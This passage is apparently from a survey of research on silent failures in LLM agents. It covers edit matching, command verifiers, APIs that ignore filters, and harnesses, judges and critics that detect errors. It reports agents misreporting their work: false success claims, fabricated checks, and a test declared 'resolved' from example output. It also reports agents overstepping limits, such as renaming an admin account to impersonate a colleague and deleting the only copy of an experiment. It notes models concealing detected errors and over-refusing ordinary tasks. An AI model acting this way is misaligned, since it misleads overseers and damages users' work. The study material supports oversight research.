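1. If the quoted text is shorter than a set minimum, refuse.
2. Look for an exact match, then for one that ignores spacing. If there is exactly one, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, rank similar passages. Apply the edit to the best one only if its similarity $s_1$ is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's, $s_2$, by at least 0.20.
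4. In all other cases, refuse and report the ambiguity to the agent.

For example, if the best passage scores 0.95 and the next 0.90, the procedure rejects the edit because the scores are too close to identify the right passage with confidence. Across 8,320 trials it made one silent mistake, when the standard patch program accepted a change at a shifted position.

However, the procedure refuses many valid edits. In changed files, it correctly applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching. Per 1,000 such edits, it avoids 23 silent errors but makes about 470 fewer correct edits, or roughly 20 refusals for each error avoided. This is still worthwhile if a refusal only makes the agent reread the file and try again, while a silent error can spoil all the later work that depends on it. In unchanged files, the procedure refused none of the search-and-replace or diff edits.

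Althoubi recommends fuzzy matching only where a later check, such as a test or a review, will catch the wrong edits. An agent's own tests may be too unreliable for this, since nearly half of those that passed in FEATUREARC were false greens.

### Checking commands before they run

The same study includes a verifier for the kind of shell commands that terminal agents type. It checks that a command's syntax is valid, that the program exists, and that the program's help text lists each option. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it detected 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

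The first two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and giving a warning for an unknown option. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. The detection rate didn't fall, but none of the invalid commands contained that kind of option.

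The 95.8% figure is probably too optimistic for real use. Althoubi says the test commands were confirmed to be invalid independently of the verifier, but that confirmation used the same syntax checker, the same program lookup and the same kind of help text. The first two checks were therefore guaranteed to achieve perfect detection. Many of these commands would also have produced an error message if the agent had run them, so this half of the study is mostly about catching visible errors sooner.

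False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in practice than in the test, where 80% of the commands were invalid. If only 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the verifier would flag about 48 of them along with 95 valid ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be false.

Althoubi tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid. So it remains unknown how often agents make the mistakes in these benchmarks.

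Pre-action checks only verify that an action can take effect as written. If the sales agent's plan doesn't include excluding refunds, and the agent writes version B's code exactly where planned, the edit passes every check.

### The broken calculator

Data requests, like file edits, can go wrong without an error message. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave models a calculator that silently returned wrong answers, such as 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. GPT-3.5 solved 85.3% of the problems without a calculator, 98.7% with a working one and 22.7% with the broken one. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it.

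In this experiment, a short note that the tool can give incorrect answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Models could also often reject a wrong result when checking it was their only task. But after a warning, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

By contrast, the instruction to check each result made no difference in Kraishan's experiment with multi-step tasks, probably because a model can work out (2 + 3) × 5 for itself but can't independently know an account balance or the number of records in a database. More reasoning didn't help either. The reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions. They changed their next action more often, but recovered no more tasks.

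### Requests that a service quietly ignores

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi studied wrong data of this second kind in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). An *API* is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and a web API returns the status code 200 when a request succeeds. The team sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 returned 200 with data that didn't answer the request.

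Ten of the APIs ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and counted every record. The chemistry database ChEMBL, for instance, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that the team could test for page size returned fewer records than requested, without reporting an error.

It can be hard to say which part is at fault. An API may ignore a filter because the agent used the wrong name, which it took from incorrect documentation. Correcting the documentation, the agent's request or the API's handling of unknown names would have prevented the error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, therefore treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool.

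For the main experiment, Dip and colleagues built a catalog of 400 records and asked agents how many records met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. In the faulty runs it did one of six things:

- dropped the last filter
- ignored one particular filter
- joined the filters with OR instead of AND
- ignored NOT
- reported at most five records
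- added one to the count

Each fault recurred on every call, so repeating the request gave the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs.

### Finding evidence in a plausible number

A wrong count looks just like a right one, so the harness has to send further requests to expose it. Let $N(F)$ be the count that the API returns for a filter $F$ made up of conditions $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and let $F_{<k}$ be the same filter without the last condition. Every record that meets $F_{<k}$ either meets $C_k$ or doesn't, so a correct API must satisfy

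$$N(F) + N(F_{<k} \wedge \neg C_k) = N(F_{<k})$$

Suppose the shop has 500 orders in March, of which 460 are sales and 40 are refunds. A correct API returns 460 for March sales, 40 for March orders that aren't sales, and 500 for all March orders, so the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the `Type` filter returns 500 each time, so the first two counts add up to 1,000 instead of 500. The harness can detect this error without having the correct count of 460. It repeats the test for each condition in the filter.

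Checks that look only at the response do much worse. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a system that learns what normal responses look like and attaches a warning to unusual ones. On faults modelled on real production incidents, it caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. In the catalog experiment, its rules triggered in only 3.5% of the faulty runs, and 72.2% of the answers were still wrong.

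### Why a warning wasn't enough

Dip and colleagues then varied what the harness did after a count failed the test. It could attach a warning, or attach a warning and also permit the agent to answer that the count "cannot be determined". Their own system, SilentGuard, withholds the count. It runs the request once more, and if the count fails again, it removes the number from the response. It rejects any answer based on an unchecked count, and after two rejections it answers "cannot be determined" on the agent's behalf. The table gives the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer:

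| Action after a failed test | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Count withheld | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warning alone barely helped the open models, although the agents clearly noticed it. In an earlier version of the test, they reported the flagged count after 64.4% of the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

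Dip and colleagues conclude that models give a number by default because training and grading reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. The task also encouraged this by asking for the answer in the form `count=<n>`. Once the prompt allowed "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. That 18.2% is an average across models, which ranged from 0% for one open model to 59% for another. Allowing the agent to abstain helped very little without the test. When the prompt described the danger and allowed abstention, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

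The harness also needs evidence for blocking to help. In a separate comparison, an LLM judge rated each count as trustworthy or suspect. When the judge saw only the request and the response, 71.7% of the final answers were wrong if its verdict was advisory, and 70.8% were wrong if the harness blocked suspect counts. When the judge also saw the results of the extra requests, 71.2% were still wrong with an advisory verdict, but only 6.1% were wrong with blocking.

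The gap between 70.1% and 1.7% exaggerates the effect of enforcement, because the message that replaces a withheld count also tells the agent that it may answer "cannot be determined". Comparing 1.7% with 18.2% is fairer. SilentGuard's figure is also low partly because the harness refuses to accept a count that hasn't passed. But hiding the failed count also reduces errors, since 8.8% of answers were wrong when the harness enforced the same rule and left that count visible. Many agents kept changing the request until some other count passed the test, then reported that one.

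Asking the models to run the test themselves was no substitute for the harness's warning. The three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of them. The harness's warning also lowered their fault-free accuracy, to 71.8%, and the team doesn't explain why. Those runs took place on a company platform, and the team can't release the logs.

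### Abstaining and recovering

SilentGuard replaces most wrong answers with "cannot be determined", which made up 95.8% of its answers in the faulty runs. Correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of 100 tasks hit a fault, the team's figures imply about 68 right and 22 wrong answers without a guard, compared with 65 right and 2 wrong with SilentGuard. The trade was worse on six new fault types that the team wrote after finishing the system. In a test of the harness without a model, wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

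The team also tried letting the harness recompute a failed count using a different method. On the original faults, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. On the new faults, 102 of 216 counts were wrong, and the harness had marked 49 of those as verified. Like a false green, that label can lead users to stop checking.

Agents recovered far more often when the harness could report what was wrong with a request. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly changed. Without a guard, 89.8% of the open models' answers were wrong and 3.5% were right. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 21.3% and raised right answers to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from a much simpler check, which compares the filter names in a request with the API's published list and rejects the request before sending it if any name is unknown. The agent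 then receives an error and the list of valid names, much as the exception in version A identified the missing column.

Results were worse for APIs that take filters as part of a free-form query, because the list of names doesn't show how to write the query. On the gene database of NCBI, a US government centre, 57% of answers were still wrong, compared with none on ChEMBL.

The name check also misses a valid filter with a badly formatted value. The nature-observation service iNaturalist silently ignores dates written as DD/MM/YYYY. When the documentation recommended that format, every answer was wrong with the name check alone. SilentGuard detected that changing the date didn't change the count, and wrong answers fell to 20.0%. But only 2.9% of all answers were correct, because the agents learned that the filter had failed but not how to write the date.

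The test misses faults that produce no contradiction. If a search for `batch_1` also counts `batch_10`, and a search for everything else leaves both out, the numbers still add up. The test can also raise a false alarm when fields have missing values. An order with a blank `Type` might count as neither a sale nor a non-sale, and the numbers would then not add up even though the count of sales was right.

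The test covers only the conditions the agent sends. In version B, the agent requests the March orders without mentioning refunds, so a correct API returns those orders and the harness does not withhold them.

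## Agent runs in which nobody acted on the evidence of an error

A harness can expose a wrong count from an API by sending further requests and comparing the results. In many failed runs, it wouldn't need further requests because the record of the run already contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al., November 2026) measured how often this happens and what the agents did with the evidence.

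The main example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm. The agent has to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. It is logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It guesses two web addresses and tries two searches, without success. Then it opens a chat with another colleague, Mike Chen, greets him as "Alex" and asks for the repository's address. For the next 81 turns, the agent reports that it is waiting for Alex to reply. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

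Nothing crashed, but the screen showed evidence of error. The directory now listed two people named Alex Turner, and the chat header showed that the message had gone to Mike Chen.

### What happened to the evidence in 95 failed runs

The study's sample doesn't include that run. It consists of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents share a task. In 88 of the runs, the agents had to answer a question, often by searching the web. For each run, the annotator identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then looked for anything in the record that contradicted that error.

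The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and another two thirds of the run typically passed before the failure appeared. In 42% of runs, the original error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent had made up a fact, a result or a check.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. The agents treated it in three main ways:

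- In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it.
- In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.
- In 7, an agent acted on the evidence, but the run failed anyway.

So in 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence and none acted on it.

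Evidence can also get lost when one agent reports to another. In a second published example, an agent had to test a fix for a slider that blocked other controls in a plotting library. Its test script opened a window that somebody had to operate by hand, so the only output was a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem "has been resolved", but added, "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the test results and ended the task.

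Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), but no response removed the faulty state. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the belief that had led it into a loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

Some of these results follow from the study's design. Wang and colleagues included only failed runs and recorded only errors whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that an agent fully corrected after reading the evidence would not have counted. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, and the lack of complete repairs is almost guaranteed. The 72% is more informative. If anything, evidence should be rarer in failed runs, because it gives agents a chance to recover.

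Anthropic's Claude, an LLM, did all the annotation, and the study has no human annotations of the evidence for comparison. Humans had labeled the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 59% of those, Claude's choice of the original error was within one step of the human label, although the two labels mark slightly different things. An annotator that knows a run failed probably also sees contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.

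*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Human annotators located the first mistake in 2,518 runs, including runs that went on to succeed. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Coding agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because their environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more often that something was wrong, but without such feedback they stayed stuck.

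Using several agents doesn't ensure that one of them will act on the evidence of an error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a joint decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Sometimes a minority of agents had the right answer and the group suppressed it.

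### Unread evidence and missing evidence

An error is silent if it leaves no evidence or if no agent reads the evidence, because neither case triggers a check. The two cases need different remedies. If nothing in the record contradicts a wrong result, as with a plausible count from a faulty API, the harness has to gather new information. In version B of the sales task, the record already contains the evidence, so a reviewer only has to compare the owner's request with the agent's code.

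Of the 95 failed runs, 27 contained no evidence of the error. Exposing those errors would have required a new observation or a rule that rejects claims without a source.

Even an agent that reads the evidence may not act on it, as happened in the 19 runs with an acknowledged contradiction. The agents that Dip and colleagues tested also often reported a suspect count despite a warning.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

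For each run, the annotator also listed the controls that could have observed the error and reached the faulty state. A run could have several:

| Control | What it does | Runs reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the working agent didn't use | 70 (74%) |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, the limits and the criteria for success at the start | 64 (67%) |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the environment before the agent acts on it | 41 (43%) |
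| Stall rule | Stops a run that is making no progress, or asks for help | 38 (40%) |
| Source record | Stores where each fact came from | 36 (38%) |

In the Alex Turner run, a task contract that ruled out changes to the user directory would have prevented the renaming. A check on the recipient would have caught the message to Mike Chen, and a stall rule would have ended the wait after a few identical turns.

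Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough to correct it in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to state shared with other agents, so restoring one agent's state would not have removed it.

Restoring an agent also leaves its effects on other systems in place, such as the renamed account. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent got an explicit error when it ran out of disk space, and corrected it by clearing the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but clearing it raised no error, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

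Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so the table shows what each control might have reached but not whether it would have fixed the error. The 74% for independent judges looks particularly optimistic given the results of Rahman and colleagues, who asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks.

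Judge models struggle even to tell whether a run succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claim to have completed a task when the database shows otherwise. Five judge models read these runs and successful ones. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even when it had the full task specification. The judges tended to trust a confident closing message.

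Training a detector on labelled runs worked better. A simple text classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout that located mistakes better than the six large models. When they used its scores to choose among an agent's candidate runs, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one assistant

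Benchmark runs end within minutes or hours, but a silent failure in a system that runs continuously can last for weeks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's chat apps. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, yet the failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

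Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Mechanism | Example | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Correct code meets unexpected behaviour in the operating system | A text tool stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days | 1, plus 6 sub-events |
| Wrong design assumptions | The code relies on something that isn't true in real use | A program read an LLM's output by line position, so one missing line put the wrong text in every later field | 4 |
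| Swallowed or diluted errors | A layer of software drops an error or removes its cause | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" | 5 |
| Fabrication | The system turns faulty input into plausible content | An LLM announced a software release that had never happened | 4 |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | Somebody forgets an operational step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the problem | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule | 8 |

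The 60-day failure belongs to the last class. Backups to an external drive were failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also denied disk access to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

Wu calls the fabrication pattern *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In one incident, a malformed character cut off a request to a model, which produced an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the channel that the next step read as data. That step asked an LLM to find common themes in the owner's notes. The LLM instead received a batch of messages about HTTP errors and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a popular site for sharing AI models. The owner received the analysis in a routine digest. Sending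 log messages to a separate channel kept them out of the LLM's input.

This failure began with an explicit signal, but the component that received it treated it as subject matter. In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for fixing the computer.

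A harness can also hide an obvious error by itself. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This result came from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. That share may be high because the owner was unusually attentive. The record is also of little use for judging the tests, because Wu included only incidents during which every automated indicator stayed green, which excluded any problem that a test caught in time.

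The same selection affects Wu's audit of the first 15 incidents. The automated checks already in place would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. With the checks added afterwards, the system would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15 (87%).

Checks can fail silently too. Wu tests each new check by deliberately introducing the fault it should detect. One such test raised no alarm, which revealed that 67 existing checks had been running an empty piece of code for months and reporting a pass every time.

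### How common are silent failures?

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 255 reports of bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. The reports covered two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 reports (42%), followed by 71 crashes, 34 visible error messages, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs.

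In one of the silent cases, Codex summarized a long conversation to save space but left out the files it had already edited, then made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, it described starting a development server and inspecting network traffic, though it lacked access to the necessary tools. The log contained no such calls, but the user had to check it to find that out.

Whether a mistake stayed silent depended largely on whether it broke a rule that the software enforces. The error was silent in 54 of 67 reports of a model ignoring an instruction, but in only 9 of 62 reports of a model giving a tool an unexpected argument. Silent errors made up 68% of the reports for Codex but 11% for LangChain, which often raises an exception when it can't interpret a model's response.

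Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *MAESTRO*. They ran multi-agent systems with small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and classified 75.17% of the failures as silent. Most of these answers left out something necessary, and the rest contained a wrong fact. Empty answers, exceptions and timeouts counted as explicit failures. The boundary between silent and explicit failures isn't firm, because an LLM sorted them. When one system apologised that its tools could not answer a question, one judge model called the reply an empty answer, which is an explicit failure, and another called it a wrong fact, which is a silent one.

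In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in messages between agents. Of the resulting failures, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of faults they chose.

The table shows how differently these studies define and count silent failures:

| Material | What counts as silent | Share |
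|---|---|---|
| Bug reports for four agent projects | A wrong result with no exception, warning or retry loop | 42% of reports |
| MAESTRO's multi-agent systems | An incomplete or factually wrong answer | 75.17% of failures |
| Agents with planted message faults | A failure with no immediate signal | 20.7% of failures |
| Advani's customer-service agents | A false claim of success | 35.6% of failures, 6.2% of all runs |
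| Wu's personal assistant | A failure during which all indicators stayed green | 100% of incidents, by selection |

The same system could produce different shares of silent errors depending on what is counted. Suppose an agent fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, with 120 crashes and 80 wrong answers that trigger no check. Silent errors then make up 40% of failures but 8% of runs. If users report 60 of the crashes and notice only 10 of the wrong answers, silent errors make up 14% of the bug reports. If an engineer writes up only the failures that every test missed, silent errors make up 100% of the write-ups.

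Bug reports probably understate the share of silent errors, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. The 255 reports are also a narrow selection from an initial 32,373, because Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that involved a call to a model, had attracted enough discussion, and depended on a particular response.

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. Using the same definition throughout, Advani found that false claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so the customer too can notice when a repair hasn't worked. The tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

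## Acting on a predicted failure

If agents overlook the evidence of an error, a second model could watch the run, predict that it will fail and step in early, but this can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that predicted failure well in *The Intervention Paradox*. Acting on its warnings cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's.

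### Accurate warnings, worse results

The critic is a small LLM trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether its whole run succeeded. On new tasks it had an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that 94% of the time, it gave a higher failure score to a random step from a failed run than to a random step from a successful one.

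When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness intervened in one of two ways. *Rollback* undid the agent's last action and let it choose again. *Append* left the action in place and added a warning to reconsider. The team tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, giving four variants.

To see what the interventions changed, the team ran each task with and without the critic. A *recovery* is a task that fails without the critic and succeeds with it. A *disruption* is a task that succeeds without the critic and fails with it. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that recover, and $d$ the share of successful tasks that the interventions disrupt. The success rate then changes by

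$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

Intervention pays when $pr > (1-p)d$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

This is the break-even accuracy for repeated revision, stated in terms of failures instead of successes. The critic's accuracy matters only because it affects $r$ and $d$. A perfect critic would never interrupt a successful run, so $d$ would be zero.

The table shows results on 100 questions from HotPotQA. The values of $r$ and $d$ come from pooled data on HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

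| Agent model | Success alone | Success with critic, four variants | $r$ | $d$ | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 56% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 75% | 36% |

Out of 100 questions, MiniMax-M2.1 alone gets 64 right and 36 wrong. The critic's interventions correct 12% of the 36 wrong answers, or about 4, and ruin 35% of the 64 right ones, or about 22. The success rate should fall by 18 points, but it fell by at least 25.5, so the pooled rates seem to understate the disruption on HotPotQA. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation gives a loss of 3 points, which is within the observed range.

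### Why good predictions didn't help

The timing of the critic's interventions hardly mattered. In one test, Qwen-3-8B scored 51% when the critic triggered the interventions and 49% when the harness intervened equally often at random.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs in which the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another warning, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

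A high AUROC can also mislead when the labels describe whole runs, because a critic can score well by identifying hard tasks without detecting whether the agent's latest action was a mistake. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only properties of the task, before the agent acted.

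Explaining the problem to the agent didn't reliably help either. When the harness replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### A pilot test, or a choice among finished attempts

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring $p$, $r$ and $d$ on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic, and deploying it only if $p$ is safely above break-even. They tried this with Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld. In a 50-task pilot, the agent failed about 89% of the time, with $r \approx 0.12$ and $d \approx 0.56$. Break-even was $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, so they could expect intervention to help. On all 202 tasks, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

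Anyone who has run such a pilot can count recoveries and disruptions instead, because $p$ exceeds break-even exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The formula is mainly useful for predicting results on tasks with a different failure rate, and the prediction holds only if $r$ and $d$ stay the same. They may differ between tasks. Qwen-3-8B's disruption rate was 22% on the question sets and 56% on ALFWorld, though the ALFWorld figure is rough because only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded without the critic.

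When $d$ is larger than $r$, the team suggests letting the agent finish several attempts and choosing the best, because choosing can't disturb a finished run. On HotPotQA, a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, while always choosing the better of two finished attempts would add 6.7 to 11.0.

Real selectors often pick the wrong attempt. In a small test on questions where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the critic picked the right one for 7 of 11 questions with GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 with Qwen-3-8B. More encouragingly, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that retrying finished runs in which the agent had low confidence worked better than intervening during a run. Low confidence midway often didn't predict failure, because the agent later switched to another line of search.

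The gain from two attempts also shows how much results vary by chance. If taking the better of two Qwen-3-8B runs adds 11 points, then just rerunning the agent turns about 11 failures into successes per 100 questions, and about as many successes into failures. One set of 100 runs with the critic had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so chance may account for many of them.

### Comparing two futures of the same run

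In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed most of this chance variation by copying a run partway through and continuing one copy with an intervention and the other without. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, always output the most likely next word, so the intervention was the only difference between the two copies.

In ALFWorld, the harness intervened with a *refresh*, running an extra `look` command to show the agent its current surroundings. In some runs, the team had first introduced a silent error by showing the agent an outdated observation from two actions earlier. Across 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation had been correct, the counts were 2 and 6.

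The agent rarely needed the new information. In separate runs with outdated observations, the refresh rescued ten tasks, and eight of them also succeeded when the harness ran the command but hid the result. The interruption alone may be enough to change what the agent does next.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy that separately estimates whether the agent has received wrong information, whether the run will succeed if left alone, and whether it will succeed after a refresh. On 300 new runs, the policy raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs and disrupting 2. It never interrupted the 75 runs with correct information. A simple error detector that intervened about as often raised success by 2 points, and the 1-point difference could be due to chance.

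### What waiting costs

Some errors need no intervention because the agent will fix them anyway. In the runs Duan and colleagues annotated, agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps. Waiting is therefore cheap for a typical recovery and expensive when none comes. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. (Easier tasks probably account for part of that gap.)

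*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports that in failed runs that triggered a warning, an average of 47% to 64% of the tokens came after the first warning, depending on the level of the task. Stopping at the first warning would have saved those tokens, but it would also have ended any run that was going to succeed despite a warning.

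Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict which errors will persist and which the agent will fix. Depending on the agent's model, 70% to 72% of the errors it flagged as persistent did persist, and it flagged 59% to 75% of all persistent errors. ReCoF needs the step where the error occurred as input, so something else would first have to find a silent error. The team didn't run any interventions, so the study doesn't show whether outside help could fix the flagged errors.

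### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state can predict an error that its text doesn't reveal. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied *hidden states*, which are a model's internal activations. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that estimates the chance of a wrong answer from a weighted sum of these activations:

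$$P(\text{error} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state at the end of a solution, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from 100 mathematics problems, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B on 200 new problems. The model's stated confidence barely differed between wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) and correct ones (4.87). The probe's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models tested on new problems.

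After only the first step of a solution, the probe already scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals errors that it detects internally. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the word classifier didn't have, so the probe may partly be detecting hard problems. Difficulty can't explain everything, because when the 3B model got a problem right in some attempts and wrong in others, the wrong attempts had higher error scores on average. For Qwen2.5-14B, that difference was small (0.50 against 0.45).

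The team then tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers:

| Method | What the team did | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Weakened or reversed the error signal during generation | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Selection | Chose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62%, against 75% for a majority vote | 70%, against 75% for a majority vote |
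| Self-correction | Asked the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching | Replaced hidden states with those from a correct attempt | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

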